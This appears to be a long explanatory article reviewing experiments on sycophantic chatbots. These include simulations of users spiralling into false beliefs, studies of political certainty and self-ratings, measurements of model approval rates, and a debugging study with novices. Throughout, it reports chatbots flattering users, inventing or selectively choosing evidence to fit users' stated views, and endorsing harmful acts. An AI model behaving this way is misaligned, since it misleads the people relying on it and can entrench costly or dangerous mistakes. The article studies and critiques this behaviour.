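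Most of the difference in confidence comes from the groups whose confidence fell. Two confirming sequences raised confidence by less than ten points, while random ones cut it by more than fifty. In this task, agreement mainly kept people from losing confidence they should have lost.

The evidence on finding the rule is weaker than the "five times" comparison suggests, because the difference between confirming and disconfirming sequences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). More people also dropped out before the final rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%). Dropout can't explain the random group's fall in confidence, because its average would still have dropped by about 48 points if none of the missing people had changed their ratings. A larger limitation is that participants couldn't propose their own sequences, unlike in Wason's original puzzle. Outside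 the laboratory, Ines could ask the chatbot about a firm whose customers all left after the first box.

### When agreement feeds on itself

In a long conversation, a chatbot's agreement also affects what the user says next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this feedback could explain "delusional spiraling", in which long chats leave people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. It cites the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 cases. One involved Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

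Their model has a user who is unsure whether a claim is true, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure of the claim, she asserts it in 70% of her messages.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
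4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each reported piece of evidence multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, either for or against the claim. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when a user becomes 99% sure of a false claim. A user who starts at 50% reaches that point once the pieces for the claim outnumber those against it by twelve.

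One study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals, in which the user becomes sure of something false, were very rare. They were significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiralled and the other half became just as sure of the truth, because the chatbot reinforced whichever side each user voiced first.

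When a chatbot gives sycophantic replies 80% of the time, a user who grows more confident in the false claim gets more replies that favour it. While she is evenly split, 48% of the replies favour the claim. Once she is 90% sure of it, 80% do, because she now asserts it in most of her messages.

Starting confidence therefore makes an enormous difference. Chandra and colleagues started their users at 50% and report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. Applying their rules to other starting points gives these approximate chances of a catastrophic spiral:

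| Initial confidence in the false claim | Impartial chatbot | Chatbot that is sycophantic in 80% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | Under 1% | 9% |
| 50% | Under 1% | 44% |
| 70% | 2% | 85% |
| 90% | 8–9% | Over 99% |

A user who starts out more confident is more likely to keep a belief after talking with this chatbot, whether the belief is true or false. Suppose Ines and Paul each discuss many claims with it, and each starts out on the right side of 70% of them, but Ines is 90% sure every time and Paul is 70% sure. By the figures in the table, Ines would become certain of a falsehood in about 30% of her conversations and Paul in about 32%. The rates are similar because Ines almost never corrects her mistakes, while Paul corrects more of his but also loses some of his correct beliefs. With an impartial chatbot, the rates would be about 3% for Ines and 1% for Paul.

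These percentages depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose for convenience. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds and never looks anything up. The chatbot can also invent any evidence the user would like. Chandra and colleagues suggest that real models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time, based on SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact. But Batista and Griffiths note that models in that test abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the 50–70% figure probably overstates how often models ignore the truth.

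This user is "ideal" only in that she does the arithmetic perfectly. She starts from the false belief that the chatbot is impartial, so Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could still pick the piece the user would like best. It still caused spirals, but fewer.

The second remedy was to make the user aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that they estimate how sycophantic it is as they talk. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. They declined at higher levels, where the user could easily spot the pattern. When the chatbot was also limited to true evidence, informed users spiralled more often than they did with one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

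For informed users, the remaining danger is small. By probability theory, if a user has an accurate picture of her source and starts at 50% confidence, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

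In the simulations, half of the users escaped the spiral even when the chatbot was sycophantic in every reply, and users who initially doubted a false claim were considerably less likely to spiral. Popular accounts have overstated the risk. For example, United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed", however sceptical the user is at the start.

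### Political certainty and feeling better than average

Real conversations can also make people surer. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 Americans talk briefly with chatbots in three experiments. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design of each one:

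- In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm their views, told it to question them, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.
- In the second, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5.
- In the third, 1,183 people used GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts, and others only validated the user or disagreed.

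Participants rated their position and their certainty before and after the chat. Sycophantic chatbots made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked with a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which a sycophantic chatbot usually provides together. The facts caused most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation caused most of the enjoyment. This fits the number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's economic experiment, the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted people's choices better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did, although that result is only a correlation.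 A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore still make Ines overconfident by listing six reasons why meal kits sell and one why they don't.

Greater certainty about gun control doesn't count as overconfidence, since there is no agreed answer to score people against. The self-ratings come closer to measuring overconfidence because they measure overplacement, the tendency to rank oneself too high relative to others. If most people in a group rate themselves further above average after a chat, the group's self-ratings have become less accurate overall.

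The strongest effects also came from chatbots with special instructions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable ones had only occasional effects. An ordinary chatbot may agree too weakly, or include too many opposing facts, to change someone's political attitudes in a short conversation.

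### Experiments that found smaller effects

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, obtained much weaker results from 200 Americans, who held 597 discussions about content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant talked with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to judge claims on their merits and change its position only for a good reason. Another had no special instructions, the third was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, and the fourth strongly sycophantic.

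| Version of the chatbot | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions (p = 0.67). However, this measure counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "neutral". Opinions moved away from neutral less often with the objective version, so some of the changes probably went in different directions.

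Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. Participants who used the objective version had about five times the odds of losing confidence of those who used the ordinary one. This result rests on few cases. The percentages imply that confidence fell in about 22 of 158 discussions with the objective version and 5 of 138 with the ordinary one, and the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the ordinary one, the opposite of what we would expect if sycophancy raised confidence.

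The study was also too small to rule out moderate effects. With about 150 discussions per version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly 16 percentage points in how often opinions changed. The gap would actually need to be larger for the same chance of detection, because each person took part in about three discussions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study over three weeks, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, so that validation could do harm.

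People with the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly surer than those with the neutral one. They didn't rate themselves significantly further above the average person than the neutral group did (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.26). When they compared themselves with specific people in their lives, the difference was 0.11, which might be chance (p = 0.08). Rathje and colleagues' experiments did find inflated self-ratings, but their participants discussed politics and rated themselves around the time of a single chat, so the results don't directly conflict.

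In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who chatted with the ordinary model felt surer of their final decisions than people who decided without a chat. They were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions with a right answer, so at least some of the extra confidence was probably justified. The chat did not make them significantly surer of the choice they had first leaned towards; people can gain confidence because a chatbot helped them change their minds.

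Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to allow for the slant they are used to. In the business quiz, Paul would be doing this if he multiplied his odds by 1.24 instead of 4. If so, a chatbot should mislead people mainly when it is more sycophantic than they expect. When the researchers told the model to make participants feel confident in their leaning, 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, up from 62%. People who leaned in opposite directions converged by only 0.03 standard deviations, down from 0.22.

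### Why the results differ

These experiments compared agreeable chatbots with different alternatives, and that accounts for part of the disagreement.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Confirming and disconfirming examples | Slight rise against a clear fall |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots | Rise against a fall |
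| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic and challenging chatbots | Higher with the sycophantic one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots | No significant difference |
| Naveed and Fain | Four versions, from objective to strongly sycophantic | No significant difference in average change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot and no chat | Rise in confidence in the final choice |

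Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a disagreeable one overstates how much confidence agreement adds, because the difference also includes the confidence that disagreement takes away. In the number puzzle, confidence was 30 points higher with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones, but confirming examples raised it by only about 10 points. But in *What's the Difference?*, the study of spoken advice on self-diagnosis, agreement had a larger effect than disagreement.

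An ordinary chatbot is already sycophantic, so it makes a poor neutral baseline. In Naveed and Fain's study, the unmodified model chose the answer matching the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of two-choice questions about language research. An assistant that ignored the user's view would be expected to match it about half the time. Making such a model more sycophantic tests only the effect of the added agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues built their neutral chatbot by using a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies.

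The subject probably matters too. A new fact can settle a question about tax or a number sequence, so even a slanted chatbot may correct more errors than it reinforces. People have usually heard the main arguments about abortion already, so they have less to learn from a chatbot, and it may do more to remind them of their own side's case. This explanation remains a guess because no single experiment has asked the same people both kinds of question with the same chatbots.

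### Why people prefer agreeable chatbots

People could avoid much of this by choosing a chatbot that challenges them, but most don't. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Ines and Paul made a similar mistake in the business quiz when they mistook agreement with their own views for an independent opinion.

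In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

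Jason Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"), describes a similar result from an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart. They asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot produced much the same results as the validating one.

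Hall and Hart's results concern enjoyment and effort, and provide little evidence about whether agreement makes people overconfident. Longer replies may show deeper thought, but people also have more to answer when a chatbot raises an objection. People can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision.

Users' preference for agreement seems to level off at about the amount ordinary chatbots already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that last difference could be chance. Naveed and Fain found that people rated the ordinary version about the same as the two sycophantic ones for respect, trust and satisfaction. The objective version scored lower than all three on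 respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary one on trust. But when a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version was still right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

The disagreeing chatbot was also instructed to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, so participants could have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. They might have liked a warmer chatbot more, even if it corrected them just as often.

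In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people trusted sycophantic chatbots more even as those chatbots made them surer that they were right in a personal conflict. Developers who train chatbots on user ratings that reflect this trust would reward the behaviour that misled those users.

### Whether confident users gain more

None of these results shows whether agreement has a larger effect on people who were already confident. Batista and Griffiths recorded how sure participants were of their first guess but reported only average changes for each group. Naveed and Fain adjusted their results for initial confidence but did not report testing whether the effect varied with it. Rathje and colleagues measured certainty before the chat, but their published summary gives average effects. Lee's account of Hall and Hart's experiment also contains only averages.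 Conlon and Schwardmann asked people before the chat which way they leaned, but did not ask how confident they were until after the decision.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot's effects on the main outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. They did not run the same test for self-confidence.

Some of these researchers could still use the data they have to test whether an agreeable chatbot affects confident people differently, but simply comparing people who started with high and low confidence would mislead them. People's ratings vary a little from one moment to the next, so those who give an unusually high first rating tend to give a lower second one even without a chatbot, and those who start unusually low tend to rise. This pattern, called regression to the mean, would make the effect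 of agreement look weaker among confident people than it is. To allow for it, researchers could compare people who started at the same confidence and then talked with either a neutral or an agreeable chatbot.

The choice of scale could reverse the answer. Suppose such a comparison produced these invented results:

| Invented data | Confidence after a neutral chat | Confidence after an agreeable chat | Difference in points | Odds multiplied by |
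|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who started at 70% | 72% | 90% | 18 | 3.5 |
| People who started at 90% | 88% | 97% | 9 | 4.4 |

Agreement raised confidence by twice as many percentage points in the unsure group, but the increase was larger in the confident group when measured in odds. This means that confident people treated the same agreement as stronger evidence. A five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", like the one Naveed and Fain used, can't show which group treated agreement as stronger evidence, because researchers can't convert its labels into odds.

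## Which users are most at risk

Few experiments on agreeable chatbots have tested whether agreement affects confident people more, but several have looked at other traits, including personality, experience and trust in AI. The largest of these is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. From three experiments with 2,405 people, they conclude that "almost anyone" can be susceptible to an agreeable chatbot. The experiments show a clear effect on the average participant, but they could easily have missed large differences between kinds of users.

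### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often AI models approve of users' actions. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages in which people described something they had done or might do. They then calculated the share of approving replies among those that clearly approved or disapproved of the action.

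| Messages | Number | Models approved | People approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Descriptions of harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The article's headline figure is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be the average gap across the three sets in percentage points, rather than a relative increase. On requests for advice, people affirmed users' actions 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%, whereas a relative increase of 49% would have given 58%.

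The headline approval rates leave out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority. According to the full counts in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, GPT-5 took a clear position on harmful acts in only 502 of 6,421 replies. It approved in 57% of those 502, or about 4% of the total. When all replies to requests for advice are counted, the approval rate is 39% for GPT-5, 18% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 12% for people. The models still approved more often than people did, but much less often than the headline rates suggest. The human replies were top-voted Reddit comments and advice columnists' answers, which may be blunter than a friend's.

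### Discussing a real conflict

Two of the experiments used imagined conflicts. In one, someone tells their family at Christmas that their wife is pregnant, three weeks after their brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants imagined being that person and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

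The table shows the difference that approval made, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

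In the live chats, people's average rating of how right they had been was about 4.2 with the disapproving chatbot and 5.2 with the approving one. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who talked to the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who talked to the approving one.

Part of that one-point gap comes from people losing confidence with the disapproving chatbot. The experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The approving chatbot was more realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as it did when the researchers gave them the same conversations.

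It is also unclear how many people in the live chats ended up further from the truth. Reddit readers had judged the people in the imagined conflicts to be in the wrong, but nobody judged the participants in the live chats, and the researchers deliberately chose types of conflict in which either side could have a point. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have misled them.

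### The traits the researchers measured

The preprint lists these traits:

- age, gender, and race or ethnicity
- attitude towards AI
- how many AI models people had heard of, how many they used and how often
- the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness), measured with ten questions in total

Neither this list nor the published article's main text includes self-rated judgement, self-esteem or calibration, so the study can't show whether someone like Ines is more susceptible than someone like Paul.

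None of the traits significantly changed how much approval raised people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its answers or their wish to use it again. But in the first experiment, approval had a stronger effect on how right people felt about their own conduct when they had a more positive attitude towards AI. The effect grew by about 0.3 points for each point on the attitude scale. The live experiment did not clearly replicate this result (p = 0.08).

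In the second experiment, people who considered the adviser more objective responded more strongly to approval, feeling more in the right and less willing to make amends. Trust may have made them more vulnerable, but participants rated the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so those the reply persuaded may have called it objective for that reason.

The same experiment tested trust more directly by telling a random half of participants that the reply came from a person and the other half that an identically worded reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, rating it about half a point lower for competence and a full point lower for integrity, but its approval affected their judgement about as much as the supposed person's did. General suspicion of AI may therefore protect users less than the link with objectivity suggests.

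Correcting for many tests can hide a real difference, as the results for willingness to make amends show. Cheng and colleagues tested about 20 traits for each outcome and could expect about one to fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance, so they required stronger evidence. For each extra point of positive attitude towards AI, approval reduced willingness to make amends by a further 0.21 points in the first experiment (p = 0.005) and 0.20 in the live one (p = 0.015). Neither result was significant after the correction. But the two estimates come from separate samples and are almost the same, and pooling them gives a p-value of about 0.0002, which is small enough to remain significant after correcting for every trait and outcome in the table.

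Approval may not have caused this difference. The live experiment's regression results imply that people who liked AI were considerably more willing to make amends after the disapproving chatbot criticised them, but only slightly more willing after the approving one supported them. They seem to have paid more attention to criticism. If so, a positive attitude towards AI increases a chatbot's influence in both directions and is a risk mainly when the chatbot is wrong.

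### What a null result can hide

Suppose the researchers had measured self-rated judgement in the live experiment and split the 800 participants into a confident half and an unsure half. The average effect on feeling in the right was 1.03 points, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.26. From that interval, it is possible to work out how large a difference between the halves they could have found:

- standard error of the average effect = (1.26 − 0.81) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.115
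- standard error in each half = 0.115 × √2 ≈ 0.16
- standard error of the difference between the halves = 0.16 × √2 ≈ 0.23
- difference with an 80% chance of detection = 2.8 × 0.23 ≈ 0.64

The next table applies this to several possible differences. The last column includes the correction for 21 traits, the number implied by the preprint's corrected results for the live experiment.

| True difference | Effect in each half | Chance of finding it in a single test | Chance after the correction |
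|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.88 and 1.18 | 26% | 4% |
| 0.5 points | 0.78 and 1.28 | 59% | 20% |
| 0.64 points | 0.71 and 1.35 | 80% | 40% |
| 1.0 point | 0.53 and 1.53 | 99% | 91% |

Even if approval affected confident people nearly twice as strongly as unsure people (1.35 against 0.71), the corrected test would miss the difference more often than not. The researchers would need about 7,000 people to have an 80% chance of finding the 0.3-point difference after the correction. Using everyone's exact score instead of splitting them into halves would help somewhat, but ten questions on five personality traits allow only two per trait, which makes each trait harder to measure.

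The rating scale also stops at 7, so someone who already rates their conduct at 6.5 can raise that rating by only half a point. A stronger response among confident people could therefore go undetected. The preprint describes ratings of rightness only after the live chat, so there is no starting rating to identify the people near the top of the scale.

None of this suggests that confidence matters. The results for the measured traits are consistent with people being equally susceptible, but also with some being one and a half times as susceptible as others.

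### Novices who can't spot the mistake

Lack of knowledge is a more obvious source of risk. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic machine learning training to repair two faulty programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors, such as unbalanced data. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10–15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help.

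Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions from another AI model that could see the solutions. The only difference was that one had an instruction to be sycophantic.

Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. Students asked about as many misconceived questions and relied on the chatbot about as often in both conditions, but they spent more of their time following bad advice with the sycophantic one.

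Bo and colleagues also had students rate 12 statements about the program before and after each task, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot reduced students' confidence in their wrong beliefs, while the sycophantic one made no clear difference. Neither significantly changed confidence in correct beliefs. The main harm in this task was that mistaken students missed a correction, much as the confirming examples in the number puzzle mostly kept people from losing confidence.

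Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only things like tone or formatting. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. They realised that their programs had improved less with the sycophantic chatbot, but some blamed themselves. One student thought their own questions to that chatbot had been worse.

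Two students went wrong in different ways. One asked the sycophantic chatbot about a mistaken idea, got code for it and spent several turns trying to make the irrelevant code run. This student later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The other was wrongly convinced that a program was not overfitting, which means fitting its training examples too closely to work on new ones. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected this directly, but the student dismissed the correction and rated the chatbot as unreliable. The first student resembles Paul and the second Ines, although neither case shows how common such behaviour is.

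The gap between 5% and 49% is probably larger than it would be with ordinary chatbots, because the less sycophantic version had indirect access to the solutions through the list of misconceptions, and the other was explicitly instructed to agree. The researchers also encouraged students to state their own theories. In pilot tests, students who simply asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both chatbots.

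All 24 students were novices, so the experiment couldn't compare them with experts. It also didn't test whether sycophancy harmed confident novices more. Before the tasks, students answered five questions about machine learning and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers turned these responses into a score that combined knowledge and calibration. They adjusted their results for this score but didn't test whether the effect of sycophancy varied with it. With 24 students, such a test would have had little chance of detecting a difference.

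### Experience with AI

Bo and colleagues tested whether familiarity with chatbots mattered. Among students who used them less, sycophancy lowered the confidence-weighted accuracy of their beliefs by about 22 points on the 200-point scale. Among heavier users, the estimated loss was only about 4 points. Heavier users may have learned to be wary of agreement, though they were no more likely to notice it in this experiment. Fifteen of the students used chatbots every day, so the less experienced group had at most nine people.

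In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident in their answers but judged their own performance less accurately. The 246 American participants answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once for each. On average they got 13.0 right but estimated at the end that they had got 16.5.

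The "AI literacy" scores come from a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand and evaluate AI, not from a test of those skills. Someone who overrates their own abilities in general could score highly on it and also overestimate their score on the logic problems. In that case, the result would have more to do with self-rated ability than with knowledge of AI, which would make it especially relevant to confident users. But the experiment measured how people judged their performance and did not vary whether the chatbot agreed with them.

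People may have overestimated their own scores mainly because they overestimated ChatGPT. After the test, participants thought ChatGPT alone would have scored 17.7, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts. They thought they would have scored 11.6 without it. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people who took the same test unaided averaged 9.45. If the two groups were similar, people overrated ChatGPT by about four points and themselves by about two. A modest person who trusts a chatbot too much could therefore be as overconfident about their joint work as someone who thinks highly of their own reasoning.

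Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which only half the participants used AI, and all could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately. The conclusion was the same, so careless estimates are an unlikely explanation. But the size of the error depends on the model. Today's best models would probably solve nearly all of these problems, so a user who expected to get 17 out of 20 might be too pessimistic.

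### Why low scorers always seem overconfident

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the pattern in which the worst performers overestimate themselves most, while the best slightly underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues report that it disappeared in their sample, although their averages seem at first to show the opposite. If the effect held for people who use AI, weak performers would be an obvious group to worry about.

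| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate | Overestimate if everyone had guessed 16.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Second | 59 | 14.0 | 17.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Third | 55 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Highest | 22 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. But the last column shows that the difference between groups would be even larger if everyone had guessed the same score. As in the surveys on false news, a low score is enough to produce a large gap between guessed and actual scores.

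Luck adds to the problem. If 400 people each had a 65% chance of solving each of 20 problems, and all predicted their expected score of 13, the quarter with the lowest scores would average about 10.3 by chance and the quarter with the highest about 15.7. The bottom quarter would seem to overestimate themselves by 2.7 points and the top quarter to underestimate themselves by the same amount, even though all 400 had the same ability and knew exactly what it was. This is another case of regression to the mean.

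A simple remedy is to sort people by their scores on half of the problems and measure overestimation on the other half. In the imaginary group, the apparent difference would disappear, because bad luck on ten problems doesn't carry over to the next ten. Fernandes and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to their own data and to Jansen and colleagues' data. They found the Dunning–Kruger pattern among people who worked unaided but not among those who used ChatGPT.

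The likely reason is that ChatGPT did much of the work for everyone. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and apparently none scored higher. With scores so close together, differences in people's own reasoning ability were harder to see. AI use spread overestimation more evenly across participants, so a low score no longer reliably identified those who misjudged themselves.

### Reasoning ability and trust

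Some people are better able than others to reject a chatbot's wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 15 points when the assistant was wrong, compared with working alone. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

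People who trusted AI more, and those who scored lower on reasoning ability, accepted the AI's wrong answers more often. The assistant did not adapt its answers to what each person already believed, so this was overreliance on a mistaken AI, not a response to sycophancy. Good reasoning may protect users less when the AI repeats their own mistake.

Trust in AI is the trait with the most consistent support across these studies, since people with a favourable view of AI responded more strongly in both Cheng and colleagues' work and Shaw and Nave's. But trust was varied at random only by labelling responses as human or AI, and the label made no clear difference to how people judged their own conduct. People who trust AI may also differ in other ways that make them easier to influence.

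### What makes agreement costly

Susceptibility is only one part of a user's risk. For a particular decision, the expected extra loss from sycophancy is roughly

chance that the user is wrong × chance that the chatbot endorses the mistake × increase in the chance of acting on it × cost of the mistake

Accuracy determines the first part, and the stakes determine the last. Calibration, trust in the AI and access to feedback mostly affect the third. A well-calibrated person tends to have doubts when she is wrong, which gives her a reason to check. A person who trusts the chatbot gives its endorsement more weight. Feedback can reveal a mistake before it does much harm, as when a cook tries a new recipe on friends before adding it to the menu.

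Feedback helps only if the user can interpret it. Bo and colleagues' students could see their program's performance figures at any time, yet they still missed most of the possible improvement when they used the sycophantic chatbot. They could tell from the figures that something was wrong but not what to change. Ines is in a worse position with her meal-kit plan, because she may have to wait a year to learn how many customers stay after the half-price first box.

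The person with the most to lose overall may not be the one flattery harms most, and an example with invented figures shows why. Ines, Paul and Rosa are each considering investing $40,000 in a plan of their own.

| Invented data | Rosa | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan is flawed | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the chatbot endorses a flawed plan | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of investing in a flawed plan without a chatbot | 50% | 85% | 30% |
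| Chance of investing after an endorsement | 55% | 95% | 60% |
| **Expected loss without a chatbot** | **$2,000** | **$13,600** | **$4,800** |
| **Extra expected loss from endorsements** | **$100** | **$800** | **$2,400** |

Ines has by far the largest expected loss, but endorsements add three times as much to Paul's, because she would probably have invested anyway. The gap narrows if the alternative is an honest chatbot. Suppose a clear warning would cut the chance of investing to 50% for Ines and 10% for Paul. An endorsement instead of that warning would then raise her expected loss by $3,600 and his by $4,000. If she were more open to criticism than this, as some of the older research on defensive confidence suggests, the endorsement would add more to her expected loss than to his.

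Rosa's risk is low because she is seldom wrong about catering and can recognise many of a chatbot's mistakes. She has neither advantage in other subjects. If she asks about a tax scheme with the same assurance, she is a confident novice, and her success in catering may make her slower to notice it. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect people even in their own field.

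The table separates what studies have shown about each kind of user from what seems likely.

| User | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Confident expert | Experts can accept an AI's error when it matches their own | Low risk within their field, and higher risk in subjects where they feel equally sure but know less |
| Confident novice | Sycophancy leaves novices' misconceptions in place, although no study has compared confident novices with unsure ones | The largest total losses, because they act on many mistakes and have little reason to check |
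| Unsure novice | People adopt an AI's answer more often when they have little confidence in their own | The largest change in behaviour after an endorsement, but also the most benefit from an honest correction |
| Person in a mental health crisis | Individual cases link agreeable chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide | The most severe harm, because the stakes are highest and doubt or outside help may be hardest to reach |

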